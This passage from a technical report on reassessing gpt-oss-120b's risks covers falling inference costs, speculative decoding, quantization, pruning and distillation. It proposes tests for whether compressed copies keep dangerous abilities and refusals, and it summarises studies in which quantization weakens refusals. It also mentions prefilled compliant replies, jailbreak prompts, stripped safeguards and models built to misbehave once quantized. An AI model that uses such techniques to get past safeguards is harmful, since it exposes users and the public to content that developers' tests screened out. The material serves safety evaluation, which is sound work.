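New software also raised output on existing chips. On the day OpenAI released the model, Nvidia reported up to 1.5 million tokens a second from one GB200 rack, or about 21,000 per chip. In October 2025 Nvidia reported a maximum of 60,000 per chip on the closely related B200, and said that software had cut the cost of gpt-oss tokens by four-fifths in two months, to two cents per million. Nvidia sells these chips and chose the settings. The later gains that vLLM measured on Blackwell chips were smaller. Maximum output rose 38 percent, which lowers the cost per token by about 28 percent, and speed when serving few users rose 13 percent. Much of the saving from software therefore seems to have come within weeks of release, when engineers were still adapting their programs to a new model.

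Storing a model's numbers in fewer bits makes it cheaper to run, but also changes the model. According to IT-Online, the hosting company DeepInfra cut the cost of one large model from 20 cents per million tokens to 10 by moving to Blackwell chips, and then to 5 by using fewer bits. OpenAI had already published gpt-oss-120b in about 4 bits, so its hosts had little to gain from the same change.

### Speculative decoding step by step

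Because reading memory takes longer than arithmetic, a large model can check five tokens in nearly the same time as it takes to write one. Speculative decoding takes advantage of this, usually with a small model trained to imitate the large one. One round works as follows:

1. The small model drafts *g* tokens in a row, and the large model processes them all in a single pass.
2. The system goes through the drafts in order and keeps each one with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the large model's probability for it and *q* the small model's.
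3. At the first rejection, it discards that draft and everything after it, and draws a replacement in proportion to max(0, *p* − *q*).
4. If it keeps every draft, it draws one extra token from the large model's probabilities for the next position.

Suppose only three tokens are possible. The large model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the small model gives them 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The small model drafts A too often, so the system keeps A only five times out of seven, which lowers its probability to 0.7 × 5/7 = 0.5. The system always keeps B and C. The remaining 0.2 of the time, it rejects A and replaces it with B, the only token to which the small model gave too low a probability. This raises B's probability to 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3, which matches the large model. The output has the same distribution as if the large model had run alone, although a particular run may produce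 different text.

In this example the system keeps a draft 80 percent of the time. If *a* is this acceptance rate and each draft has the same independent chance of passing, a round always produces one token, produces a second with probability *a*, a third with probability *a*², and so on. The expected number of tokens per pass of the large model is

1 + *a* + *a*² + … + *a*^*g* = (1 − *a*^(*g*+1)) / (1 − *a*)

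With *a* = 0.8 and *g* = 4, this comes to about 3.4 tokens per pass. Eight drafts would raise it only to 4.3, and it would stay below 5 however many drafts were used, because a long run of guesses almost always contains a mistake. If the small model agrees with the large one only half the time, four drafts give 1.9 tokens per pass.

Drafting also takes time. If drafting each token takes a fraction *c* of the time of a large-model pass, the speed-up is the expected number of tokens divided by (1 + *gc*). With *c* = 0.05, the expected 3.4 tokens give a speed-up of 2.8. The formula also assumes that checking several tokens takes no longer than writing one. This becomes less accurate as batches grow, because a full batch already keeps the chip's calculating units busy. Speculative decoding therefore saves most for users who want fast answers, and may save little for someone producing text in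 bulk at the lowest price.

Baseten, a hosting company, was using the method with gpt-oss-120b in the week of the model's release. Nvidia says that a new draft model tripled the number of tokens each chip could produce when every user received 100 tokens a second. It also says that output rose from 6,000 to 30,000 tokens per chip, a fivefold increase, so some of the gain probably came from other software. Some models can do their own drafting. DeepSeek trained R1 to predict several tokens at once, and Chen and colleagues found that using this feature raised output per chip by up to two to three times at the same speed per user.

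#### When the guarantee fails

Some systems keep more drafts by relaxing the acceptance rule. For example, a system might accept any draft to which the large model gives a probability of at least 0.1. In the case above, all three tokens would pass, and A would appear 70 percent of the time instead of 50. The system would run faster, but its output would follow the small model's probabilities. If the small model refuses fewer harmful requests, or is less accurate on a dangerous subject, the same may become true of the whole system. Capability and refusal tests of the large model alone would then not measure the behavior users get.

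The exact rule preserves the behaviour of whichever large model does the checking, including a copy whose safeguards someone has removed. A small model trained to imitate the original will probably predict the altered copy's words less accurately, which would lower the acceptance rate. The altered copy would then run more slowly than the original, but the small model would not change its answers.

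### The price history of gpt-oss-120b

Old prices are hard to find, which is why Gundlach and colleagues had to search archived web pages. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b most likely had a typical price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens. Seven of the 23 offers on OpenRouter's list still had that price in late November 2026. It was also the standard price on the product page of one host, Doubleword (*GPT OSS 120B*), before the company withdrew the model. Some hosts may have charged less at launch, so the price falls in the table are upper estimates.

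| Price of gpt-oss-120b | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Fall from the likely launch price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely typical price at launch | $0.15 | $0.60 | |
| OpenRouter's listed price, May 2026 | $0.039 | $0.18 | 3.8 and 3.3 times |
| Cheapest offer, November 2026 | $0.03 | $0.15 | 5 and 4 times |
| Cheapest offer above 200 tokens a second, November 2026 | $0.05 | $0.25 | 3 and 2.4 times |
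| Average that OpenRouter's customers paid, November 2026 | about $0.10 | about $0.37 | 1.6 times |

The May price comes from LLM Reference's *gpt-oss-120b on OpenRouter*. The averages in the last row weight each host's price by its share of the tokens. Most of the fall in the lowest price had happened by May 2026, and the listed price dropped by about a fifth over the next six months.

The cheapest offers are among the slowest. Two hosts charged $0.03 and $0.15 in November 2026 and delivered 11 and 22 tokens a second. The fastest host charged $0.35 and $0.75 and delivered 822. More than 60 percent of the tokens went to hosts that charged more than the lowest prices, presumably because customers wanted speed or reliability. Part of the apparent saving since 2025 may therefore come from hosts offering slower service.

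The record of hosted speeds is less complete. In September 2025 Clarifai (2025), a company that hosts models, advertised 313 tokens a second as a record. A later snapshot from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI services, shows 1,647 tokens a second at Cerebras, which makes its own unusually large chips. Ordinary hosts did not speed up as much. In November 2026 only three offers on OpenRouter's list charged $0.15 or less for input and were faster than Clarifai's 2025 figure.

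A threefold fall in running cost since release is a reasonable central estimate for a reassessment of gpt-oss-120b, with 1.5 and 5 as the low and high cases. Estimates based on a capability price would be much larger. At the MIT group's rate of 5 to 10 times a year, the cost would have fallen by a factor of about 8 to 20 in the same period, and at Epoch AI's rate for GPT-4-level science answers, by a factor of more than 120.

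### Subsidised, outdated and missing prices

A host may sell tokens at a loss to attract customers, in which case the price could rise again without any change in the technology. One check is to compare the price with an independent cost estimate. The offer at $0.05 per million input tokens and $0.25 per million output tokens averages $0.15 per million for equal numbers of each. SemiAnalysis estimates that running at a similar speed costs $0.061 per million tokens on GB200 chips and $0.439 on H100s. At that price, the host would lose money on H100s but could profit on GB200s without a subsidy. The comparison is rough because smaller companies pay more for chips than the cloud giants do and don't always keep them busy. A host that uses only half its capacity pays twice as much per token.

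List prices can also stay the same while costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues note that developers of closed models rarely change the prices of old ones. The seven offers still at $0.15 and $0.60 suggest that some hosts of open models do the same. Tracking only those seven would miss the fall in the price of gpt-oss-120b. Prices also depend on how soon customers need the output. Doubleword used to charge half as much for output if customers would wait up to 24 hours.

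Prices can even rise when cheap hosts drop an old model. Doubleword shut down its gpt-oss-120b service on 30 October 2026 and recommended newer models. Gundlach and colleagues found several such increases in their data and excluded them, reasoning that the technology had not become less efficient. That is the right choice for measuring technical progress, but anyone reassessing a model's risks also has to consider that people who rely on hosts do pay more, while people with their own hardware can keep running the weights at the old cost.

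Private users don't automatically get the hosts' low costs either. At an illustrative rent of $2 an hour, an H100 that handles 2,600 tokens a second costs about $0.21 per million tokens. If one person uses it for a single conversation at 200 tokens a second, the cost rises to $2.78. To get close to the hosted price, a private user needs enough work to fill a batch. Someone sending thousands of fraudulent messages would have enough, unlike someone asking occasional questions about a laboratory protocol.

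### From tokens to completed tasks

The cost of a task depends on how many tokens the model uses as well as the price per token. Suppose one model charges $0.50 per million tokens and solves a problem in 2,000, while another charges $0.25 and needs 20,000. The second model's tokens are half the price, but each answer costs five times as much. Gundlach and colleagues found this effect across the market. The price of reaching a given score fell quickly, but the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

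In autumn 2026, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* compared 15 hosts by their average cost per task on the firm's own tests, with the model at its highest reasoning setting. The cost ranged from $0.07 at CoreWeave, which took 11 minutes per task, to $0.76 at Cerebras, which took less than a minute. DeepInfra cost $0.09 but took 86 minutes per task, and almost a third of requests to it failed. Crusoe cost $0.12, took about five minutes and had no failures. The lowest price is therefore a poor estimate of what a user would pay for dependable work.

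Hosts also differ in how well they run the model. Within two weeks of gpt-oss-120b's release, Willison (2025) pointed out in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* that its mathematics scores differed surprisingly between hosts. In the autumn 2026 comparison, hosts' accuracy ranged from 78 to 104 percent of a reference version's. A host well below 100 percent may have compressed the model or set it up badly, so its price should not count as the cost of running the model OpenAI tested.

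Artificial Analysis's figures give the current cost of each answer, which OpenAI's assessment did not, but they don't show what the same tasks cost in August 2025. For a fixed model, the change in token prices is a fair estimate of the change in cost per task, because the model uses about as many tokens per task as before at the same reasoning setting. If token prices have fallen threefold, which is the central estimate, a task that costs $0.12 today would have cost about $0.36 at release. This method fails if users spend the saving on longer reasoning, because the cost per task then falls by less than the token price, and the model may solve more tasks.

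## Testing quantized copies for capability and safeguards

Most of the fall in the cost of running gpt-oss-120b came from better chips and serving, which do not change the published weights. People also make open-weight models cheaper to run by quantizing their weights to fewer bits. Because quantization changes the weights, a reassessor has to find out whether a quantized copy keeps the original's dangerous abilities and still refuses the same requests.

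### How quantization works

Developers usually publish a language model with 16 bits for each weight. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest of a small set of values. With *b* bits there are 2^*b* values to choose from, so 4 bits allow 16. In the evenly spaced version that Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, describe, the gap between neighbouring values is

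*s* = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^*b* − 1)

The file stores each weight as a whole number of steps above the smallest weight. It also stores the scale factor *s* and the starting point, which the computer uses to turn the whole numbers back into approximate weights.

Suppose the weights run from −0.75 to 0.75. At 4 bits, the step is 1.5 / 15 = 0.1. A weight of 0.32 lies 10.7 steps above the smallest, so the file stores 11, which the computer later reads as −0.75 + 11 × 0.1 = 0.35, a rounding error of 0.03. The largest possible error is half a step, or 0.05. The step grows to 0.21 at 3 bits and 0.5 at 2 bits, so each bit removed slightly more than doubles the largest possible error.

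One unusually large weight, called an outlier, makes the rounding coarser for all the others. If the largest weight were 3.0 instead of 0.75, the 4-bit step would be 0.25 and the weight of 0.32 would become 0.25. Quantization programs limit this by giving every small group of weights its own scale. The extra scales take up space, so a "4-bit" file with a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit starting point for every 64 weights uses 4.5 bits per weight.

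Plain rounding treats every weight as equally important. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, run sample text through the model and then choose rounded values that change its output as little as possible. This sample text, called calibration data, affects which abilities the copy keeps. Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, made a 2-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, and tuned its scales on coding sessions alone. The copy scored 77.3 percent on the AIME mathematics competition, against 97.7 percent for the original. Adding mathematics, science and ordinary conversation to the sample raised the score to 86.0 percent. Tests of a copy calibrated on general text may therefore understate how much ability in a specialised subject a copy calibrated on that subject would keep.

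All these methods quantize a model after training. A developer can instead simulate the rounding during training so that the weights adjust to it. This takes more computing but usually preserves more ability. OpenAI did this when post-training gpt-oss-120b.

### Memory and hardware

At 16 bits, each weight takes 2 bytes, so a model with 100 billion parameters needs 200 gigabytes. The table shows how this shrinks with fewer bits per weight, not counting the scales or the working memory for users' text.

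| Bits per weight | Memory for 100 billion parameters | Smallest common hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 200 GB | Three 80 GB data-centre processors |
| 8 | 100 GB | Two 80 GB data-centre processors |
| 4 | 50 GB | One 80 GB data-centre processor |
| 3 | 37.5 GB | One 48 GB workstation card |
| 2 | 25 GB | One 32 GB consumer card |

Smaller models can run on ordinary computers sooner than larger ones. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters takes 54 GB at 16 bits, 27 GB at 8 bits and 14 GB at 4 bits. Kim's 3-bit file takes 10.1 GB and the 2-bit file 6.8 GB, so a model that needed a data-centre processor at full precision can fit on a gaming card.

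Smaller copies also run faster because the chip reads less data for each token. On one workstation card, Kim's copy produced 89 tokens a second at 3 bits and 112 at 2 bits.

### What survives at each precision

Models lose almost no accuracy at 8 bits and usually only a little at 4 bits. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Storing both the weights and the intermediate results in 8 bits barely reduced accuracy, and storing only the weights in 4 bits reduced it by about one percentage point. The losses were serious at 3 bits, especially for small models. The smallest model lost 1.4 points at 4 bits and at least 10.7 at 3 bits.

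Difficult tasks suffer most. Liu and colleagues found that hard mathematics problems lost up to four times as much as easy ones. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) gives these scores for one reasoning model quantized with GPTQ:

| Test | 16 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 91.1 | 91.1 | 90.1 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 50.0 | 58.1 | 41.9 |
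| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 45.6 | 45.6 | 30.0 |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.7 | 38.4 | 27.2 |

The jump in the science score at 4 bits is probably due to chance, since the test has only 198 questions. With AWQ instead of GPTQ, the 3-bit copy scored 48.0 in science but again only 30.0 on AIME, which suggests that knowledge is easier to preserve than long reasoning. In a long answer, an early mistake can make the later steps wrong too.

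#### Agents and long contexts

Agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools, seem to lose little capability at 4 bits. García-Carrasco and colleagues gave Qwen models a program's source code and a description of a flaw, and asked them to construct an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. Qwen3.5-27B succeeded in 18 of 30 runs at 16 bits, 17 at 8 bits and 19 at 4 bits. The test is directly relevant to cyberattacks, but with only ten tasks it could have missed a moderate loss of capability.

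*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss in four coding models at 4 bits, although the largest model's share of problems solved fell from 13.9 to about 11 percent, a drop that was close to significant. Dong and colleagues, as cited by García-Carrasco and colleagues, found that 4-bit models lost only 1 to 3 percent on tool use but 10 to 15 percent on real-world applications. An agent that can run its code and see the errors may be able to correct mistakes caused by rounding. Someone following a model's advice in a laboratory gets slower and less certain feedback, so the coding results may not apply to biology.

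Short tests can overstate how well a model quantized below 4 bits handles long tasks. Kim compared copies of Qwen3.8-27B on DeepSWE, a set of 113 software tasks that each take an agent about 150 tool calls, with a median context of 92,000 tokens. One 3-bit copy scored within a point of the original on AIME math problems but solved only 63 percent as many DeepSWE tasks.

| Copy of Qwen3.8-27B | Bits per weight | DeepSWE tasks solved, as a share of the 16-bit model's |
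|---|---|---|
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.16 | 90% |
| Unsloth UD-Q3_K_XL | 3.80 | 93% |
| GSQ-RCO IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 63% |
| EXL3 2.20 bpw | 2.91 | 24% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.85 | 72% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ2_XS | 2.27 | 32% |
| NariQ | 3.00 | 107% |
| NariQ | 2.50 | 105% |
| NariQ | 2.00 | 75% |

NariQ is Kim's own method, which calibrates on text the original model wrote while working as an agent. The figures for the other copies come from Unsloth, a company that publishes quantized models, which used a different agent program. Kim also gave each copy only one attempt per task, so the true loss at 3 and 2.5 bits could still be 4 or 5 points on the benchmark. Even so, two copies with 3 bits per weight performed very differently. A finding that low-bit copies have lost a dangerous ability can therefore go out of date when somebody publishes a better rounding method.

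#### Two bits

Simple quantization methods fail badly at 2 bits. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes* (2026), plain rounding to 2.79 or 1.88 bits left three small Qwen3 models with zero accuracy on all five tests of mathematics and programming. Further training restored much of their ability to give short answers but less of their ability to sustain long derivations. In *Right On Q*, Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had more success with long reasoning by training the quantized model on its own output. At 2 bits, their copies of two Qwen3 models scored more than 10 points higher on average than copies made with the best rival method.

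Some failures at 2 bits look like lost ability but are easy to repair. In *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026) found that 2-bit models often repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Detecting the loops and using 16-bit computation for part of the work raised Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics test from 17.2 to 74.2 percent. The repair requires higher-precision weights, so it gives up some of the memory saving.

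Low-bit models can also write longer answers. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) traces this effect mainly to problems the original model could already solve. Liu and colleagues saw it only in copies that had lost a lot of accuracy. In the GPTQ results above, answers were about 15 percent longer at 3 bits than at 4. The chip reads a quarter less data for each token at 3 bits, but because the answers are longer, each one is only about 14 percent cheaper if memory speed determines the cost.

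### Why an unchanged average can hide changed answers

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly. After quantization, it gets 40 of those wrong and 40 of the other 300 right. Its score is still 70 percent, but 80 answers have changed. If most of the new mistakes are in biology and most of the new successes are in law, the copy is worse at biology than the original, and the overall score doesn't show it.

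Dutta, Krishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, call these changes "flips". Most of the quantized models they tested stayed within 1 percent of the original's accuracy, yet Llama 2 70B changed 3 to 8 percent of its answers at 4 bits. In *The Vulnerability Window* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B had to judge which of two answers was better. Quantizing it to 4 bits changed 6.37 percent of its decisions, but corrections and new errors nearly balanced, with 94 of one and 96 of the other, so accuracy moved by only 0.07 points.

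Flips are more likely on some inputs than others. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) summarises research which found that quantization did most damage where the original model was already unsure. *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLMs?*, by Chang, Zhang and colleagues, compared 50 pairs of methods at 3 and 4 bits and found that large errors tended to occur on the same passages of text, with an average correlation of 0.82. Questions that cause errors in one quantized copy are therefore useful for testing another.

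Quantization can also change how a model solves problems. In Mehboob and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 27 problems at 16 bits, 17 of them without running any code. An AWQ copy solved 25, all after running code and revising it. Despite the similar scores, the copy would do much worse without a way to run code.

### What happens to refusals

Quantization can sharply reduce a model's refusals of harmful requests without reducing the quality of its ordinary text. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested six models of up to about 7 billion parameters in 51 combinations of model and format. In nine combinations, text quality stayed level or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of those nine were among the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ at 4 bits. The refusal rate fell most for Llama 3.2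 1B, by 62 points with AWQ and 68 with GPTQ.

The effects were much smaller for GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a program many people use to run models on their own computers. At Q4_K_M, a popular 4-bit setting, the refusal rate changed by less than 3 points in all six models. At the 2-bit setting, it changed by up to 16 points.

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou quantized the key-value cache of 11 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, leaving the weights unchanged. Mistral-7B lost 15.2 percent of its refusals, although a standard measure of how well it predicts text worsened by only 3 percent. A host can therefore weaken a model's safeguards without changing the file its developer published. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families.

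Quantization also affects safeguards other than refusals. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, report that social bias emerged in three models as precision fell.

In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) reached a more reassuring conclusion after testing nine models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and collecting about 322,000 responses. For seven of the nine models, attacks succeeded no more often on the 4-bit copies, made with AWQ, than on the originals. The clearest exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safeguards before quantization. Its attack success rate rose from 18.5 to 36.0 percent. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) found that a Llama model could stay safe even at 2 bits when quantized with AQLM,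 while AWQ reduced safety on one of their two tests.

A model's maker can also deliberately build it to behave differently once someone quantizes it.

### Why the studies disagree

Kadadekar and Prasad and Pal both tested AWQ at 4 bits, so neither the method nor the number of bits explains their disagreement. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, offers the best explanation so far. The study covers three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, and the effect of 4-bit rounding differed in each:

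- Qwen2.5-3B became less safe in one respect. When Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant reply for it, the quantized copy went on to produce harmful content 6.2 points more often than the original, according to an AI judge. Human labels put the increase at 19.4 points, with a wide margin of error.
- Llama-3.2-3B complied with 10.3 points fewer jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. It also refused 5.7 points more harmless requests written in a similar style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.
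- Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect, using the rounding error in each weight to build altered models. Some had the errors shuffled within each group of weights, and others had random noise of equal size. On average, shuffled errors and random noise shifted the results of the two affected models by about a point or less. Reversing the sign of every error reversed the estimated effect, and doubling the errors increased it. The change in behaviour therefore depended on the particular pattern of rounding errors.

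That pattern differs from build to build. AWQ reproduced the change in Qwen2.5-3B but not the one in Llama-3.2-3B, and Q4_K_M changed neither. Two people can upload "the 4-bit version" of the same model and get copies that refuse different things. Auditing one copy therefore reveals little about another, and neither the bit width nor the loss of general ability predicts which copies will change. Kaya studied only small models and labelled the replies alone, so the effects may not be the same size in a model with 117 billion parameters.

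Qwen2.5-3B changed when Kaya wrote the start of its reply, and Llama-3.2-3B changed when it wrote the start itself, so a study using only one of these tests would have missed one of the two effects. Chance can also change whether a model refuses. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four unquantized models under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, a setting that controls how varied the output is. For 18 to 28 percent of the prompts, the models refused in some runs and answered in others.

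### A test plan for compressed copies

#### Which copies to test

People have published many quantized copies of popular models, so a reassessor has to choose which to test. The most downloaded copy at each bit width and the best-performing copy that fits each class of hardware are a sensible start. The sample should cover different rounding methods, since they produce different errors, and include copies whose refusals somebody has already removed, because attackers are likely to choose those. About ten copies would be enough for a first look at most models. For each copy, the reassessor should record the exact file, the serving program and the precision of the key-value cache.

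#### Which tests to run

Capability testing should begin with the tests used to decide whether to release the original model. For gpt-oss-120b, these were tests of laboratory troubleshooting and tacit biological knowledge, and capture-the-flag challenges. Some of OpenAI's tests are private, so outsiders would need public substitutes. Testers should also include at least one long agentic task, because most of the capability lost at 3 bits may not show up in short questions. If a copy fails a task because it repeats itself, testers should try a simple fix for the repetition before concluding that the copy can no longer do the task.

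Refusal testing needs four sets of prompts: plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, harmful requests with the start of a compliant reply already written, and harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. People should label some of the replies, because an AI judge can miss harmful content. In Kaya's tests, an AI judge found harmful content in 21 percent of Qwen2.5-3B's replies when the start was already written, compared with 38 percent according to human labels. The judge tended to miss replies that had only begun to comply when they reached the length limit.

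Each copy should answer the same prompts as the original. A control helps separate real effects from noise. Kaya used an 8-bit copy as the control. The judge's verdict changed on 3 to 10 percent of prompts, but the overall rate did not change significantly. A few changed answers are therefore not evidence of damage.

#### How many questions and repetitions

The number of questions sets a limit on what a test can detect. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, adapt a standard formula for comparing two models on the same questions:

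smallest reliably detectable change = 2.8 × √(*d* / *m*)

Here *m* is the number of questions and *d* is the share on which the two models get different results. The factor 2.8 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Solving for *m* gives these approximate numbers:

| Change to detect | Questions needed if 10% of results differ | Questions needed if 20% differ |
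|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 80 | 160 |
| 5 points | 310 | 630 |
| 3 points | 870 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,960 | 3,920 |

The 20 percent column is safer to use because 4-bit rounding changed 18 percent of the results in two of Kaya's models. The formula also shows that a small test can miss a large change. If a fifth of the 30 paired runs in García-Carrasco and colleagues' study had different outcomes, the study could reliably detect only a change of about 23 points or more. Because the runs repeated the same ten tasks, the change would have to be even larger.

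The formula applies when each model gives one fixed answer to each question. In normal use, models choose words partly at random, so a reassessor should ask each question several times. Suppose a test has 100 questions and each model has about an even chance of getting each one right. With *k* runs per question, *d* in the formula is replaced by the variance of the measured difference on a question, which is about *t*² + 0.5/*k*, where *t* is how much the true effect of quantization varies between questions. If *t* is 10 points, detecting an average change of 5 points takes about 23 runs of each question on each model. If *t* is 18 points or more, no number of runs is enough, and the test needs more questions.

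Testing a copy this way takes 2,300 answers, which would cost about $280 at the $0.12 per task that one reliable host of gpt-oss-120b charged on Artificial Analysis's tests. Long agentic tasks would cost far more, but a small research group could afford a basic check.

#### What counts as a material difference

For refusals, a change of 5 points is a reasonable threshold, provided the 95 percent confidence interval excludes zero. Kaya used the same margin to decide whether two models were equivalent, while Kadadekar flagged only falls of at least 10 points. A threshold below 5 points would require thousands of prompts.

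For capability, the reassessor should presume that the copy keeps the original's abilities until a test shows a clear loss. Otherwise, a test too weak to detect differences could make a dangerous copy look safe. A small loss isn't enough, since a copy that scores 45 percent where the original scored 50 is still about as useful to an attacker. A copy matters to the reassessment if it keeps most of a dangerous ability and runs on a cheaper class of hardware than any earlier version with that ability. Pruned models and small models trained by imitation need the same comparison.

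### Whether refusals matter if anyone can remove them

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove its refusals, so a determined attacker gains nothing when quantization weakens them by accident. Kaya accepts this objection and doesn't present the forced start as a realistic attack on a model the attacker already holds. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, so ready-made copies are also available. For estimates of deliberate, serious misuse, the objection is correct, and the useful test measures how much capability remains in a low-bit copy with its refusals removed.

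Most people who download a 4-bit copy only want a model that fits their computer. A small company might use one to answer customers, or a parent might install one for a child. They expect the refusals that the developer tested and have no reason to check whether the copy still has them. Tse and colleagues list the unintended loss of safeguards as an accident risk, citing evidence that further training on harmless data can cause it. Quantization can also cause this loss, without any further training. Some people also ask for something harmful on impulse and give up when the model refuses, though nobody knows how many.

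Refusal tests are therefore worth running, but evaluators should use the results to estimate accidents and casual misuse. The results should not raise the estimate of what a skilled attacker can do. If money is short and the concern is biological or cyber attacks, evaluators should run the capability tests first.

### How much further gpt-oss-120b can shrink

Nearly all of gpt-oss-120b's weights are stored in a format called MXFP4, which uses 4 bits per weight plus an 8-bit scale shared by each group of 32 weights, or 4.25 bits per weight in total. The model takes up about 65 GB, compared with about 234 GB at 16 bits. OpenAI ran its release tests on a model designed for this format, so the tests already covered a model with most of the memory savings that quantization can offer.

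Training gpt-oss-120b for the MXFP4 format probably made a difference. When Kaya converted three other models to MXFP4 after training, the conversion damaged their text prediction more than any other working format that Kaya tried on all three. Those results don't apply directly to gpt-oss-120b, because training could adjust its weights to the format.

Quantizing the whole model to 3 bits would shrink it to about 44 GB, small enough for a 48 GB workstation card. At 2 bits it would take about 29 GB and fit on a 32 GB consumer card, but with little room left for long texts. Kim's results suggest that a good 3-bit copy could keep nearly all of the original's ability, but they come from one model that is a quarter of gpt-oss-120b's size and uses all its parameters for every token. gpt-oss-120b was also trained to reason partly through reinforcement learning, and Liu and colleagues found that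 quantization harmed a model trained that way more than models trained by imitation.

Anyone reassessing gpt-oss-120b can therefore skip the unmodified 4-bit files and concentrate on copies at 3 bits and below. Copies fine-tuned at higher precision and then rounded back to 4 bits also need testing, since they carry new rounding errors. Hosted versions that compress the key-value cache need testing too, because they may refuse less often even though they use the weights OpenAI published.

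## Testing distilled models for inherited capability

Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can then run on hardware far too weak for the teacher. A quantized copy has the same layers as the released model and nearly the same weights, but a student is a new model that may have a different design, come from a different company and share no weights with the original. A reassessment of gpt-oss-120b therefore has to cover what its students have learned as well as copies of the model itself.

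### What a student learns from

Suppose a teacher is about to write the next word of a sentence and gives "heat" a probability of 60 percent, "light" 30 percent and "gas" 10 percent. A student can learn from the full output probabilities, which include all three numbers. If the teacher gives each possible token *v* the probability *p*(*v*) and the student gives it *q*(*v*), training reduces the sum

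Σ *p*(*v*) log(*p*(*v*) / *q*(*v*))

at every position in the text. The sum is zero only when the two models agree completely.

A student can also learn from the teacher's written answers. Training then uses only the words the teacher chose and makes the student more likely to produce them. Each example carries less information, so the student needs more examples. Training on reasoning traces works the same way, but the text includes the teacher's intermediate steps as well as its answer, so the student learns to imitate both.

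These methods need different kinds of access. Distilling from full probabilities requires the network's raw output, which for gpt-oss-120b is about 200,000 numbers per token, and is simplest when both models divide text into the same tokens. Any customer of a closed model can collect written answers. Reasoning traces are harder to get from closed models because companies often hide or summarise them, but full traces are available from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss. *Learning to Reason* (2025) compares 12-billion-parameter models trained on traces from each.

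Someone who has downloaded gpt-oss-120b can use all three methods without OpenAI knowing, whereas a company that serves a closed model can at least notice when an account requests hundreds of thousands of answers.

Cheaper inference lowers the cost of producing the training data, but that cost was small from the start. If answers averaged 5,000 tokens, generating 800,000 of them with gpt-oss-120b would have cost about $2,400 at the likely launch price and $600 at the cheapest price in November 2026. The fall in price has therefore not made distillation affordable for many more people.

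### Pruning and retraining

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing parts of it, and retraining then repairs some of the damage. *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration* (Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia engineers pruned and retrained the worked example. They measured how much each layer's output changed when they removed one expert block, then used a search program to set how many blocks each layer would keep, which removed about a quarter of them. The program also restricted 8 of the 18 layers that read the whole text to the latest 8,192 tokens. Nvidia then trained the smaller model on 84 billion tokens of data built from the original model's answers, followed by reinforcement learning.

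The new model, gpt-oss-puzzle-88B, has 88 billion parameters. Its average benchmark score was 100.8 percent of the original's at the highest reasoning setting and 108.2 percent at the lowest. On a single H100 with long texts, it produced 2.82 times as many tokens a second as the original, because the original often left only enough memory to serve one request at a time. On eight H100s, it produced 1.63 times as many with long texts and 1.22 times as many with short ones. Bercovich and colleagues warn that longer answers can cancel such gains, and they report an improvement of up to 1.29 times per completed request.

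*Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts* (2026) reports heavier pruning of the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Removing three-quarters of its experts cut it from 20.9 billion parameters to 6.6 billion, and its 16-bit file from about 39 gibibytes to 12. After retraining, the pruned models were competitive with specialised translation models. They still used four experts for each token, so pruning reduced memory use but not computation. Whoever prunes a model chooses which abilities to preserve, so a model that scores low on general tests may still be strong at a specialised task.

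### The students of DeepSeek-R1

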